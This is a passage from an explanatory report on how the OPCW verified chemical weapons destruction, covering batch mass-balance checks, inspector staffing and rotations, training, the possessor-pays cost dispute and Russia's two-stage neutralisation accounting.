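| Shells set aside as unsafe to drain | 2 | 2 |
| Shells drained | 298 | 298 |
| Nominal fill at 3.0 kg per shell | 894 kg | 894 kg |
| Agent weighed in the tank | 876 kg | 816 kg |
| Estimated residue in the drained shells | 15 kg | 15 kg |
| Unexplained difference | 3 kg | 63 kg |
| Amount credited as destroyed | 0.894 tonnes | None until someone explains the difference |

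The two shells set aside stay in the holding area and in the inventory. Staff estimate the residue by weighing a few drained shells before and after cleaning. In batch A, the remaining difference is about 0.3 per cent of the nominal fill, which gauge error could easily explain. Once the laboratory has passed the neutralised liquid and inspectors have seen the cut metal, the state receives credit for destroying 0.894 tonnes.

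This example bases the credit on nominal fill because states declare filled munitions that way. The annex requires them to list the number of items, the nominal weight of chemical in each, and a total for each chemical at the depot. OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2011* (2012) reports that 6,428.722 tonnes were destroyed that year, a figure given to the nearest kilogram. That precision probably comes from multiplying and adding declared weights, since tank gauges could hardly measure thousands of tonnes so exactly.

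Batch B matches batch A at every count, and only the weight reveals the problem. The missing 63 kilograms equals the fill of 21 shells. Inspectors would have several possibilities to check:

- The gauge may read low. They can have it tested against a known weight.
- Some of the mustard may have turned solid and stayed in the shells. In that case, weighing all 298 bodies would show that some are too heavy.
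- About 21 shells may have arrived empty or filled with something else. Records of each shell's weight on arrival, if the plant kept them, would expose the empty ones, and samples from tagged shells might expose a substitute.
- Someone may have diverted agent between the shells and the tank. Inspectors would compare the pipework with the drawings, check the seals and go through the camera recordings and vehicle searches.

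Ordinary variation between shells is an unlikely explanation. If individual fills vary at random by about 0.15 kilograms, the expected variation for the whole batch is 0.15 × √298, or about 2.6 kilograms, because most of the differences cancel out. Consistent errors add up, however. If the factory had filled every shell 2 per cent short, each batch would be 18 kilograms light, and an inspector might come to accept that as normal. Someone who stole a little from every batch could hide the theft in the same way. A steady loss of 1 per cent across a stock the size of Pueblo's would come to almost 24 tonnes. Inspectors therefore need to keep a running total of the differences as well as check each batch.

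The laboratory result also needs a quantity beside it. Suppose the plant turns the 876 kilograms of agent from batch A into 10,000 kilograms of liquid. A limit of 0.1 per cent would allow up to 10 kilograms of agent to remain, just over 1 per cent of what went in. If the plant used enough water to double the amount of liquid, the same limit would allow 20 kilograms. A good process would leave far less, but a percentage can't show how much agent remains unless inspectors also know how much liquid there is. (Governments also disagreed about whether such liquid counted as destroyed at all.)

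If the imaginary plant used a detonation chamber instead, it would have no drained weight. Batch B would then look exactly like batch A, and the state would receive the full 0.894 tonnes of credit for both.

### Closing the account

At the Explosive Destruction System, inspectors gave the Americans an interim report within three days of the end of each month. The Americans had three working days to add written comments, and their representative countersigned the report to show that they had noted its contents.

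The annex requires the state to declare how much it has destroyed. After each destruction period, the Secretariat confirms that declaration using its inspectors' observations. At the end of an active phase, inspectors also inventory the weapons removed from the depot for destruction and verify how many remain. Inspectors made this check at the depot for the last American stockpile on 9 August 2023, a month after Blue Grass destroyed its final rocket. They found no chemical munitions left in storage, according to Garrard Central Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention inspection a success*.

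This final check can show that every declared weapon left the depot, but it would miss any weapons that the state never declared.

### A working shift

At the main American plants, monitoring ran 24 hours a day, 365 days a year. Gardner (2021), in *DTRA Accomplishes Chemical Weapons Treaty Mission during COVID-19 Pandemic*, describes it from the perspective of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which supplied the inspectors' escorts. The OPCW typically had five inspectors at each site for six weeks at a time. With five people covering three daily shifts, at least one shift had no more than one inspector, even if nobody took a day off.

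The pandemic further reduced inspectors' physical presence. Teams shrank to four people, stayed for eight weeks and worked on site only during the day. They watched the night shift through what a US official called "virtual platforms". Destruction continued, and the OPCW kept verifying it. This shows that inspectors who were already nearby and knew the plant could cover part of the day remotely, though Gardner does not report whether they noticed less at night.

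The small Explosive Destruction System ran shorter hours, normally one ten-hour shift a day from Monday to Saturday, with Saturday reserved for maintenance and any deliveries. Inspectors relied on seals and recorders at night and on Sundays, so continuous presence here did not mean round-the-clock presence. The recorder held about a week of footage, which inspectors could use on Monday morning to review the weekend. OPCW's model agreement was written for plants that destroy weapons continuously, but other plants can negotiate changes to it.

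The facility agreement lets us reconstruct an ordinary day. In the morning, the escorts' dispatcher listed the inspectors on duty before they left their lodgings. At the site, the escorts vouched for the inspectors and their belongings. The inspectors signed the entry roster and had to leave any lighters behind. They learned how many munitions of each type plant staff planned to destroy that day, and watched staff remove any seal from the holding area.

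Inspectors then spent much of their time watching monitors in the trailer. They could see workers move and unpack the munitions, set the cutting charges and load the vessel. Those cleared to enter toxic areas could ask to watch from closer. Between operations, inspectors reviewed air-monitoring logs, laboratory results and the previous day's operations report. They reviewed the results of the liquid tests but watched the sampling and analysis in person only once a month, so for most tests they relied on the plant's laboratory.

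The inspectors had to go through an escort to ask plant staff anything. They brought their own lunch and heated it in the trailer's microwave, or joined the escorts if someone had ordered from a restaurant. If an operation ran late, the plant could extend the shift to finish it. When the site ran more than one shift, the outgoing inspectors briefed their replacements on the work in progress before the escorts drove them back to their rooms.

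## How many inspectors it took

The OPCW measures its effort in inspector-days, where one inspector-day is one inspector working on an inspection for one day. *Destruction*, by India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC), gives a lifetime total of 236,150 inspector-days over 2,053 inspections at 46 destruction facilities. That is an average of about 25 inspectors at work each day over the 26 years between the treaty's entry into force and the destruction of the last declared weapon, and 3.3 inspector-days for each tonne destroyed.

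The Indian page doesn't make clear whether its total of 236,150 inspector-days covers only destruction plants or every OPCW inspection. It can only cover plants, because OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2016* (2017) gives a larger total, 306,780, for inspections of all kinds by the end of 2016. Inspectors had spent 212,557 of those days at plants. Subtracting the 2016 plant totals from the Indian totals leaves 23,593 inspector-days and 225 inspections for 2017 to 2023. That is about 105 days per inspection, almost the same as in 2012 and 2013, so the two sets of figures are consistent.

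### Effort from year to year

The table combines the OPCW's annual figures with two estimates calculated by subtraction, one for the years before 2010 and one for the years after 2016. The third column shows inspector-days divided by the number of days in the period.

| Period | Inspector-days at plants | Inspectors at work on an average day | Plants operating | Tonnes destroyed | Inspector-days per tonne |
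|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2009 | 151,179 | 33 | Varied | 40,161 | 3.8 |
| 2010 | 14,567 | 40 | 11 | 4,915 | 3.0 |
| 2011 | 12,278 | 34 | 9 | 6,429 | 1.9 |
| 2012 | 7,202 | 20 | 7 | 4,035 | 1.8 |
| 2013 | 7,714 | 21 | 7 | 2,977 | 2.6 |
| 2014 | 8,523 | 23 | 7 | 4,084 | 2.1 |
| 2015 | 8,196 | 22 | 10 | 3,136 | 2.6 |
| 2016 | 2,898 | 8 | 8 | 2,015 | 1.4 |
| 2017 to July 2023 | 23,593 | 10 | Varied | 4,552 | 5.2 |

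The true number of people on site was probably a little lower than the third column suggests, because inspector-days seem to include travel time. According to the OPCW's *Review of the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2013), combining two industry inspections in one trip typically cuts the inspector-days for each by 25 per cent, largely by saving travel time. The effect here would be smaller, since travel takes up only a small part of a stay lasting several weeks. The ratios for 2014 and 2015, however, may be too low, because the OPCW counted the days its inspectors spent on Syria's weapons separately, but the tonnage may include those weapons.

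Inspection effort mostly rose and fell with the number of large plants operating. It halved between 2010 and 2012 as American plants finished their stocks and Libya's stood idle. It fell by almost two-thirds in 2016, when the number of working Russian plants dropped from five to one. Most of the plants still listed that year were small or ran only part of the time, so the eight plants together needed only eight inspectors on average.

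These swings were hard to predict. The OPCW planned 9,754 inspector-days at plants for 2012 and used 7,202, about a quarter fewer. The OPCW's *Programme Performance for the Year 2012* (2013) attributes the gap to unplanned stoppages in Russia, delays in restarting work there and in Libya, and an early finish in the United States. An inspectorate with resident teams has to hire enough people for the planned work, because a restart might come with only a few weeks' warning, which is too little time to recruit and train them. As a result, some inspectors have no plant to watch during stoppages.

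Keeping a team of five at all seven plants throughout 2012 would have taken 12,810 inspector-days. The actual figure was 56 per cent of that, probably mostly because of stoppages and plants that worked for only part of the year.

The OPCW counts each team's rotation at a plant as one inspection. It completed 112 rotations in 2011, 68 in 2012, 73 in 2013 and 85 in 2015. Russia hosted 63 of the 68 in 2012. The average rotation that year took 106 inspector-days, which would be three weeks for a team of five. Teams of five at American sites usually stayed six weeks, or 210 inspector-days, so teams in Russia probably changed about twice as often.

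### Why the effort per tonne varied

Between 2010 and 2011, the tonnage destroyed rose by 31 per cent while inspector-days fell by 16 per cent. A team of five uses 35 inspector-days a week whether the plant destroys a hundred tonnes or none, so the tonnage destroyed per inspector-day depends mainly on how fast the plant works, not on how productive the inspectors are.

OPCW says the yearly tonnage varies with the number of plants running, their technology, the length of maintenance periods, and whether the agent is in artillery shells, aircraft munitions or bulk containers. The type of container can make a very large difference. The next table assumes a team of five inspectors at Pueblo's main plant, where munitions held an average of about 3 kilograms of mustard each, and at a hypothetical plant that empties bulk containers.

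| Plant | Tonnes destroyed per day | Inspector-days per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Pueblo at its early rate of 125 munitions a day | 0.38 | 13 |
| Pueblo at its later rate of 300 munitions a day | 0.91 | 5.5 |
| Imaginary bulk plant | 10 | 0.5 |
| The same bulk plant, idle every other day | 5 | 1.0 |

By the last years of the programme, most of the remaining agent was in small American munitions, and the number of inspector-days per tonne rose as a result. In 2018, the OPCW verified the destruction of only 248 tonnes, at three American plants (OPCW, 2019). Its inspectors spent 3,739 days on all weapons-related work that year, including missions to Syria and Iraq, so the plants took at most about 15 inspector-days per tonne. The actual figure was probably still well above the average for the whole programme.

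Tonnage is therefore a poor basis for planning how many inspectors are needed. Planners can get a better estimate by multiplying the number of sites by the size of the team and the number of days each site will run, then adding a margin for delays.

### Five people in a 168-hour week

By the end of 2012, the OPCW was inspecting every working plant under what it called an "optimised verification regime", with about five inspectors at each. The *Review* shows that this resulted from several years' work. The Secretariat had sent the Executive Council its most recent report on optimisation at the end of 2008, and only afterwards turned its main attention to making industry inspections more efficient.

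Five inspectors was a small team compared with the American proposal of 1983, which would have needed at least six at a plant running three shifts a day. The possessor states had a reason to welcome smaller teams, since they reimbursed the OPCW for inspectors' time.

In the annual figures, plants used 3.8 inspector-days per tonne before 2010 and 2.3 from 2010 to 2015. This is consistent with a real saving, but a change in the mix of plants and munitions could have produced the same fall, so the figures can't show how much of the fall came from smaller teams.

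Instruments took over part of the work. According to the OPCW, the Secretariat might revise team sizes again, depending on the destruction work planned and the "adequacy and availability of monitoring equipment". The Secretariat also looked for further savings during regular quality-assurance visits with the possessor states. This was a partial move towards Sweden's idea of relying more on sensors, but the OPCW kept inspectors at the plants.

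How much five people can cover depends on how many hours each of them works. Keeping one inspector on duty at all times takes 168 working hours a week, and keeping two on duty takes 336.

| Hours worked by each of five inspectors | Total hours | Average number on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 1.2 |
| 48 | 240 | 1.4 |
| 56 | 280 | 1.7 |
| 67 | 336 | 2.0 |

These averages leave out handovers, meals, report writing and illness. If inspectors work 48 hours a week, a realistic roster might keep one on duty around the clock and a second for about ten hours a day. Keeping two on duty at all times would require every inspector to work more than nine and a half hours a day, seven days a week, for the whole rotation.

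A lone inspector can watch the monitors and process data and notice that a tank is emptying when it should be filling, but can't count a delivery in the holding area at the same time. If a truck arrives at three in the morning while the laboratory is testing a batch of neutralised liquid, the inspector has to choose between the truck, the laboratory and the screens, then use recordings and records to check whatever they missed. A team of five therefore works best if the plant schedules deliveries and sampling for the day, when two or three inspectors are available. The team also depends heavily on recorders that nobody can alter.

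The official record contains no sign that small teams failed. The Secretariat reported that it achieved the required aims of every inspection in 2012, 2015 and 2016. It recorded issues needing further attention at eight weapons-related inspections in 2011, four in 2012, one in 2015 and two in 2016. However, the Secretariat was judging its own work, and the number of inspections fell over this period. A smaller team might find fewer problems because there are fewer to find or because it sees less of the plant.

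### Specialists and their training

A team also needs the right mix of skills. OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2015* (2016) describes a class of 16 recruits from all four of the inspectorate's specialities. The OPCW's own laboratory gives one of these groups, the analytical chemists, extra training in taking and testing samples. If a team of five includes somebody from each speciality, only one speciality can have a second person, so the team may have only one chemist, who can't watch the laboratory on every shift.

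The 16 recruits took a 14-week course with 13 general and specialist modules. On a five-day week, that comes to 1,120 trainee-days before any of them joined an inspection team. On the 2011 course, for example, recruits studied verification policy and the destruction of weapons, learned to use the approved equipment, and carried out mock inspections at two declared facilities. They also used live chemical agents to practise detection, decontamination and safe entry to toxic areas. Nine people from nine countries joined that year. Eight finished the course, and one left the organisation partway through.

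In 2011, new and serving inspectors spent almost 5,000 days in training, while the OPCW used 16,821 inspector-days on inspections of all kinds. That is about three days of training for every ten days of inspection. Serving inspectors could choose from 123 courses, and a dozen countries helped provide the training.

Training was also one of the first activities to be cut when the workload grew. The OPCW completed 3,183 training days in 2012, 19 per cent below its plan, after cancelling many courses in the second half of the year. The total fell to 2,318 in 2013. OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2013* (2014) puts that year's shortfall at 27 per cent and attributes it to the mission in Syria, which joined the Convention that September. Syria took up 2,019 inspector-days in 2013 and 4,465 in 2014, on top of the regular programme.

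An inspectorate has to employ far more people than it has on site, because inspectors also need time for training, leave, preparation and reports. The OPCW trained 119 inspectors in 2012. OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2012* (2013) gives 11,660 inspector-days for that year, or 98 per inspector. If all the planned inspections had gone ahead, the average would have been about 120. Keeping five people at one plant all year takes 1,825 inspector-days, which at those rates would require 15 to 19 inspectors on the payroll, or three to four for every one at the plant.

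An organisation with no other duties could probably manage with fewer inspectors. The OPCW also had to be able to send a team of 30 to 50 people anywhere in the world within 24 hours if a member requested a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a suspected violation) or an investigation into the use of chemical weapons. Some of the staff who seemed spare were held in reserve for this, and the Syrian mission shows why the reserve was useful.

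### Turnover and lost experience

The OPCW normally limits its staff to seven years' service. This keeps posts open to people from many countries and makes it harder for inspectors to grow too close to plant operators. But it also means that, with 119 inspectors, the organisation has to replace about 17 people who know the work each year.

Recruitment was much less regular than that. The OPCW took on nine inspectors in 2011 and trained no new group in 2012. In 2016 it trained 39 in two groups, equal to about a third of the number of trained inspectors it had in 2012. Experienced inspectors have to teach large groups like these as well as do their own jobs, and teaching courses took 605 days of inspectors' time in 2016.

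The OPCW found it harder to retain experience as it shrank. Authorised posts across the whole organisation fell from 523 in 2011 to 482 in 2012, as destruction work declined. The Secretariat argued that it had to keep a core of weapons expertise, both for the remaining plants and in case another country with a stockpile joined, as Syria did within months. In 2013, the OPCW organised its inspectors into 11 "home teams" to maintain their different technical skills between missions.

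### Rotations during the pandemic

COVID-19 made it harder to rotate teams, because each change brought people across borders and into a working plant. The American sites switched from five inspectors for six weeks to four for eight weeks, which cut the rate of inspector arrivals by 40%.

Over a full year, the old pattern would have brought about 43 arrivals to each site. The new one needed 26, a cut of 40 per cent, while the inspector-days available each week fell by only 20 per cent, from 35 to 28. Much of the reduction in travel therefore came from longer rotations, which kept inspectors away from home for two more weeks at a time.

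The smaller teams also made it sensible to work on site only by day and follow the night shift remotely. Four people working 48 hours a week each have 192 hours in total, barely enough to keep one person at the plant around the clock. If they cover only a 12-hour day, two inspectors can be on duty throughout, and sometimes a third. This suited a plant where most deliveries and checks took place in daylight. It would have worked less well at a plant where weapons or agent moved at any hour, unless the remote link was good enough to show every movement.

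### The inspectorate after 2023

Governments began arguing about the inspectorate's future long before the last plant closed. Uzumcu (2024), a former OPCW Director-General, recalls that some countries thought a limited staff could handle industry inspections and training once the stockpiles were gone. He set up a panel under the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, which reported in July 2011 that the OPCW should remain the world's repository of expertise on chemical weapons. In *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead*, van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi (2017) found that the debate had still not produced any clear-cut decisions.

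The end of destruction removed the largest demand on inspectors' time. Destruction plants took up 73 per cent of all inspector-days in 2011. In 2016 they took up 44 per cent of those in the regular programme, not counting Syria and Iraq. Industry inspections changed much less, taking 3,213 days in 2011 and 3,059 in 2016. These inspections gave the OPCW a reason to keep an inspectorate, but visiting a civilian factory gives an inspector little practice in following live munitions through a destruction plant.

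The current Director-General has tried to preserve those skills. Arias (2024), in *In the Post Destruction Era, a Continuous Need for the OPCW*, argues that the Secretariat must keep its knowledge of weapons destruction while adding expertise in forensics and biotechnology. The OPCW opened a centre with a laboratory and training facilities near The Hague in May 2023, and it has continued to recruit. According to OPCW (2025), 11 new inspectors completed training and certification for both routine and non-routine missions.

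Syria is again a test of this expertise. In November 2025 and January 2026, OPCW teams visited eight undeclared locations that might be linked to the former government's chemical weapons programme, and took 15 samples at three of them, according to OPCW (2026). The OPCW has also re-established a continuous presence in the country, and Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction* reports that some weapons might have to be destroyed where inspectors find them. That work would need people who have monitored destruction from inside a plant. Under the seven-year limit, even an inspector who joined in the last month of work at Blue Grass would normally have to leave by the middle of 2030.

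## What it cost and who paid

A possessor state must pay to destroy its own chemical weapons. Under paragraph 16 of OPCW's *Article IV Chemical Weapons*, it must also pay for verifying their storage and destruction, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise. This rule is known as "possessor pays". The OPCW sends the inspectors, pays them, and invoices the state. Article V of the Convention applies the same rule to former production facilities, so the OPCW's accounts combine the costs under both articles.

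Paragraph 16 also allowed some of the cost to be shared. If possessor states agreed to verify each other's destruction, and the Council found their agreement adequate, the OPCW would carry out only complementary checks. All members would then pay for those checks according to the United Nations scale of assessment, which charges richer countries more. The United States and Russia had no such agreement in force when the Convention took effect, so the OPCW had to do all the verification, and the two governments were liable for its full cost.

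### The quarrel over salaries

Every member accepted the principle, according to CBW Conventions Bulletin (1998), a specialist quarterly, but the treaty does not define "costs", and governments had failed to agree on a definition before 1997. Most, including possessor states, accepted that the bill should cover inspectors' travel from The Hague. Salaries were harder to agree on because they were the largest item, at 61 per cent of the American bills for 1997. Inspectors at destruction plants accounted for 90 per cent of the American salary charges because they had to stay on site.

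*From Paper to Reality* (Kelle, 2007) traces Russia's position to an August 1988 speech in which the Soviet negotiator divided the future organisation's budget into administrative and operational expenses. He classed personnel as administrative and counted as operational only what systematic verification on a state's territory required. Under this division, a possessor state would pay for operations and all members would share the cost of salaries. The Conference reached a provisional compromise in May 1997, before Russia had ratified the treaty, and a temporary one that December. Other governments feared that the December wording would let Russia refuse to pay salaries at all.

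The United States also tried to keep the reimbursable share small. It paid about 22 per cent of the OPCW's regular budget, so every dollar moved from its invoice to that budget saved it 78 cents, which the other members had to pay. States without chemical weapons insisted on reimbursement because they would have to cover most of any shortfall. According to Kelle, they thought the possessor states were close to violating the treaty.

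Governments also looked for ways to reduce the total cost. Some suggested that possessor states verify one another's destruction. More controversially, some proposed that governments lend national inspectors to the OPCW for this work, which could have made the teams cheaper but probably less independent. The Secretariat replied that it was already saving money by combining several inspections in one trip, buying discounted air tickets and sending smaller teams to former production facilities than it had budgeted for.

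### The 1998 settlement

The Council reached a deal in September 1998, and the Conference adopted it that November in OPCW's *Costs of Verification Under Articles IV and V* (1998). The main rules were:

- The OPCW divides an inspector's annual base salary by 365 to get a daily rate.
- It charges the same average rate for every inspector. For 1998, it calculated this from a model team of seven: a team leader, five other inspectors of two grades, and an assistant.
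- For each inspection of a destruction plant, the state also pays for two inspectors to spend two days planning and two days writing the report, which adds eight inspector-days.
- For storage depots and former production facilities, the planning period is three days, which brings the addition to ten inspector-days.

The Bulletin notes that "salary" excluded common staff costs, such as recruitment, medical insurance and education grants. Possessor states therefore had to pay salaries, but at a favourable rate. *Business as Usual in Implementing the CWC?* (Kelle 1998) reports that the larger possessor states rejected rival proposals to divide the annual salary by the number of days an inspector actually worked, because this would have produced higher bills.

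The table shows the difference for an imaginary inspector who earns €73,000 a year and works 220 days.

| | Salary divided by 365 | Salary divided by 220 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily rate | €200 | €332 |
| Five inspectors for six weeks, plus eight days for planning and reporting | €43,600 | €72,300 |
| Five inspectors for a full year, without the extra days | €365,000 | €605,600 |

The agreed method recovers only about 60 per cent as much per day, which over a year pays for exactly five salaries. But if each inspector can work only 220 days a year, keeping five at work every day takes 8.3 inspectors. The regular budget has to cover the other 3.3 salaries, about €241,000.

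This overstates the loss if inspectors have days off at the site, because the OPCW counts those as inspector-days too. An inspector who works six days a week during a six-week stay works 36 days, but the OPCW charges for 42. It then recovers 70 per cent of what the higher rate would bring for the days worked, or 84 per cent if the inspector works five days a week.

The choice of divisor also mattered less than the time inspectors spent away from inspections. The average trained inspector provided about 98 inspector-days in 2012. Even if the OPCW could have invoiced all of them, it would have recovered 27 per cent of salaries by dividing annual salaries by 365, or 45 per cent by dividing by 220. Either way, other members would have paid for most of the time spent on training, leave and standby.

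The charge for planning and reporting added little at destruction plants, where eight inspector-days add about 4 per cent to a six-week stay by five inspectors. The average depot inspection in 2012 took 35.5 inspector-days, so ten more would add 28 per cent.

### Late payments

By September 1998, the OPCW had invoiced eight states, and only two had paid anything. The table uses figures from *Chemical Weapons* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the U.S. Congress. The last two columns are calculated from the report's running totals.

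| Period | Expected by the OPCW | Invoiced | Collected | Unpaid at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–1998 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 5.7 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 2000 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 2001 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 2002, to June | 2.6 (full year) | 0.4 (to February) | 1.4 | 2.1 |

*Millions of US dollars at 2001 prices.*

By the end of 1998, the OPCW had collected 4 per cent of what it had invoiced. Payments rose sharply once governments had settled the rules, but they still arrived late. American officials told GAO that the United States and Russia had often taken several years to pay because they struggled to find a source of funds and obtain appropriations. The OPCW added to the delay by sending some invoices late and others with mistakes, and states withheld payment until it corrected the mistakes. In June 2002, the United States owed $1.4 million of the $2.1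 million outstanding.

The OPCW also overestimated its income. It based its forecasts on possessor states' destruction plans, which the State Department said had overstated activity by 30 per cent or more. When a plant opened late, the OPCW saved on air tickets but still had to pay the inspectors it had hired. In 2000, it invoiced $1.8 million less than it had expected and ended the year with a deficit of more than $2.8 million. Unpaid membership contributions and rising staff costs added to its financial problems.

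When money ran short, the OPCW cut inspections of the civilian chemical industry first, because nobody reimbursed it for those. It carried out only 75 of the 132 it had planned for 2001. It also froze hiring and cut spending on international cooperation by a third. Delays at destruction plants in Russia or the United States could therefore reduce inspections of factories elsewhere.

The OPCW responded by cutting its forecasts of plant inspections by 30 per cent and counting invoices sent in November and December as income for the following year. Members considered letting it draw on its reserve, the Working Capital Fund, to cover inspection costs until states paid. The United States considered paying inspectors' salaries in advance.

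The amount states owed for verification later fell, from €3.8 million at the end of 2010 to €2.0 million a year later and less than €0.8 million by the end of 2012, according to OPCW. These totals include inspections still in progress, so some of the money was not overdue. In September 2020, however, OPCW warned that it might have to use part or all of its reserve before the end of the year unless states soon paid their overdue contributions and their verification invoices.

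### How much of the OPCW's budget the invoices covered

Verification was the largest part of the OPCW's budget in its early years. The OPCW allotted it 83.3 million of 140.8 million guilders for 1998 and about 77 million of 138 million for 1999. Most of this money came from ordinary membership contributions, and reimbursements remained a small part of the total in later years.

| Year | OPCW total | Reimbursements for verification | Share |
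|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | About $54 million (budget) | $2.6 million (forecast) | 5% |
| 2011 | €72.0 million (spending) | €4.2 million | 6% |
| 2012 | €68.1 million (spending) | €2.5 million | 4% |

Destruction plants took up most of the inspectors' time in 2011 and 2012, but reimbursements covered only the direct cost of an inspector's stay, not most of the cost of maintaining an inspectorate. The reimbursement income that the OPCW recorded for 2012 comes to about €320 for each inspector-day at destruction plants, storage depots and former production facilities, which had to cover both salary and travel. Other members helped pay for the headquarters, the laboratory, training courses and inspectors between assignments.

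The invoices also varied widely from year to year. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021) gives American verification costs of €3.5 million for the 2018 fiscal year, €352,000 for 2019 and €972,000 for 2020. Inspectors were at American plants in all three years, so the variation probably has more to do with when bills were issued than with how much work was done. The American fiscal year starts in October and the OPCW's in January, which has sometimes put the United States behind with its payments.

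### Verification compared with destruction

In 2007, Kelle judged the disputed sums "almost negligible" compared with the effort needed to destroy the stockpiles. The American budget supports this judgment. The Defense Department requested $1.49 billion for chemical weapons destruction in the 2003 fiscal year, according to Congressional Research Service (2002). In 2001, the OPCW invoiced all possessor states a total of $2.6 million, less than 0.2 per cent of that request.

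The sum in dispute can be estimated from the same invoices at about $2.6 million a year, not counting common staff costs. If salaries made up 61 per cent of the invoices, as in the American bills for 1997, they came to about $1.6 million. Possessor states would have paid none of this under the reading that other governments feared from Russia, but $2.6 million if the OPCW had divided salaries by 220 instead of 365. Salaries may have been a larger share by 2001, since inspectors were spending more time at working plants, but even doubling the estimate would leave it below 0.4 per cent of the American request.

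Russia's verification costs were also small compared with the cost of destruction, though it had more trouble finding money for either. Hansard (1998), the record of the British Parliament, gives a Russian estimate of more than $4 billion for destroying its stockpile. At about €320 a day, the 236,150 inspector-days spent at destruction plants worldwide would have cost possessor states roughly €76 million over 26 years. Even if Russia had paid all of that, it would have been around 2 per cent of the Russian estimate for destruction.

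Foreign governments offered Russia some help with the larger cost. By March 1998, the European Union had pledged up to 15 million ecus (the unit that preceded the euro), and the United States, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden had also offered aid. The British minister who described these offers said Russia was still responsible for destroying its own weapons. Together, the offers covered only a small part of the estimated cost.

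Kelle's judgement holds for the possessor states, but the dispute mattered much more to the OPCW. A difference of $2.6 million was about 5 per cent of its 2002 budget and almost as large as its deficit in 2000. It could determine whether the OPCW carried out all its planned industry inspections.

### What the host paid outside the invoices

Host states also had costs of their own, such as the workspace and cameras the United States provided at Pueblo. The treaty's general rules require the host to arrange inspectors' lodging, meals and local transport, but let it claim these costs from the OPCW. Under the possessor-pays rule, the OPCW could presumably then bill the state for them.

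Escorts probably cost the host more than the OPCW's invoices did. Keeping one escort on duty around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time employees, so two would take about ten. If each employee cost $100,000 a year, the host would spend about $1 million a year at a single plant. At the 2012 average, the OPCW would charge about €585,000 to keep five inspectors there all year.

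Any delay to destruction could cost far more than the inspections. The American budget request for 2003 included $974 million for operations and maintenance, or about $2.7 million a day across the programme. One day at that rate was slightly more than the OPCW invoiced all possessor states for all of 2001. A host therefore had good reason to resist checks that might stop the process, even if it cared little about the inspectors' salaries. The time limit on stoppages for installing equipment and the Americans' right to restart Pueblo without inspectors both reflected this concern.

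Cost also affected how thoroughly inspectors could check the weapons. Smithson's *Still Rudderless* describes an early dispute over how many American munitions inspectors could tag. The inspectors wanted to use tags both for sampling and to follow weapons from storage to destruction. American officials assumed that every tagged munition would need sampling, which was expensive, required safety precautions and might delay destruction. They proposed two tags for each storage magazine, and the two sides settled on three. The Americans insisted on three even for magazines that held two kinds of agent, though Smithson argues that those needed at least six.

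If 5 per cent of the shells in a large magazine contained the wrong liquid, sampling three at random would give only a 14 per cent chance of finding one. Across 20 such magazines, the chance would rise to 95 per cent. Sampling within the limit could therefore still detect widespread substitution, but it would probably have missed substitution confined to one or two magazines.

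## Disputes over what counted as destroyed and over missed deadlines

Inspectors at a neutralisation plant could record how much agent went into the reactor and whether the resulting liquid passed its laboratory test. But it was up to governments to decide whether that liquid counted as a destroyed weapon, and they disagreed. The answer affected how much progress Russia could report as its deadlines approached.

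Part IV(A) of the Verification Annex defines destruction as a process that converts chemicals in an "essentially irreversible" way to a form unsuitable for making chemical weapons and makes munitions permanently unusable. Each state may choose its method, but may not dump weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits.

Incineration easily meets this definition because it burns the agent and leaves no liquid. Neutralisation leaves a large volume of liquid that may still contain useful ingredients. When water breaks down mustard, for example, the main product is thiodiglycol, which chemists can use to make mustard again. The word "essentially" leaves room for two readings of such a case. A state could argue that the change is practically irreversible, since reversing it would take a working chemical plant. Another could reply that the liquid remains suitable for making weapons until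 someone destroys the thiodiglycol too.

### Russia's two stages

Russia chose to neutralise its weapons rather than burn them. According to DefenceTalk's *Russia Destroys Chemical Weapons on Schedule*, workers at Maradykovsky poured a reagent into the munitions, which turned the agent into a "reactive mass", and then removed the mass from the steel casings. The mass was processed later, in a second stage.

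Russia wanted weapons to count as destroyed at the end of the first stage. Under the existing facility agreements, they counted only at the end of the whole process, according to Kelle. Suppose a plant neutralises 100 tonnes of agent in March and finishes treating the resulting liquid in September. At a deadline in late April, the state would have destroyed 100 tonnes by Russia's method and none under the facility agreements.

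Russia had to destroy 20 per cent of its Category 1 stockpile, or about 8,000 tonnes, by 29 April 2007. In late 2006 it had reached around 16 per cent by its own method. Figures from DefenceTalk allow a rough estimate of how much depended on the choice of counting method. The Maradykovsky plant had 19,657 munitions holding 4,013.5 tonnes of agent, and had put reagent into 13,371 of them. If the munitions were of similar size, the plant had neutralised about 2,700 tonnes, or nearly 7 per cent of Russia's stockpile. If Russia only just reached 20 per cent by counting this material, it would have had about 13 per cent without it. That second figure would be higher if the plant had already put some of the material through the second stage.

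By April 2007, Kelle saw a consensus emerging in favour of the Russian method. He thought governments were willing to accept it because it would probably let Russia meet the target. Russia had also helped its case by agreeing to verification of the second stage.

The compromise protected the main purpose of verification, since inspectors could still check that nobody diverted the liquid. But it changed the measure of progress shortly before a deadline that Russia might otherwise have missed. It also removed much of Russia's treaty incentive to finish the second stage quickly, because the tonnage already counted as destroyed.

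The effect was still visible ten years later, when Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed its last chemical weapon. Russia still had thousands of tons of toxic waste to treat in the second stage, according to Green Cross (2017), an environmental organisation that had worked on the Russian programme since the mid-1990s. Green Cross nevertheless considered Russia to have met its treaty obligation, because no weapons-grade agent remained.

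### Neutralised liquid in the United States

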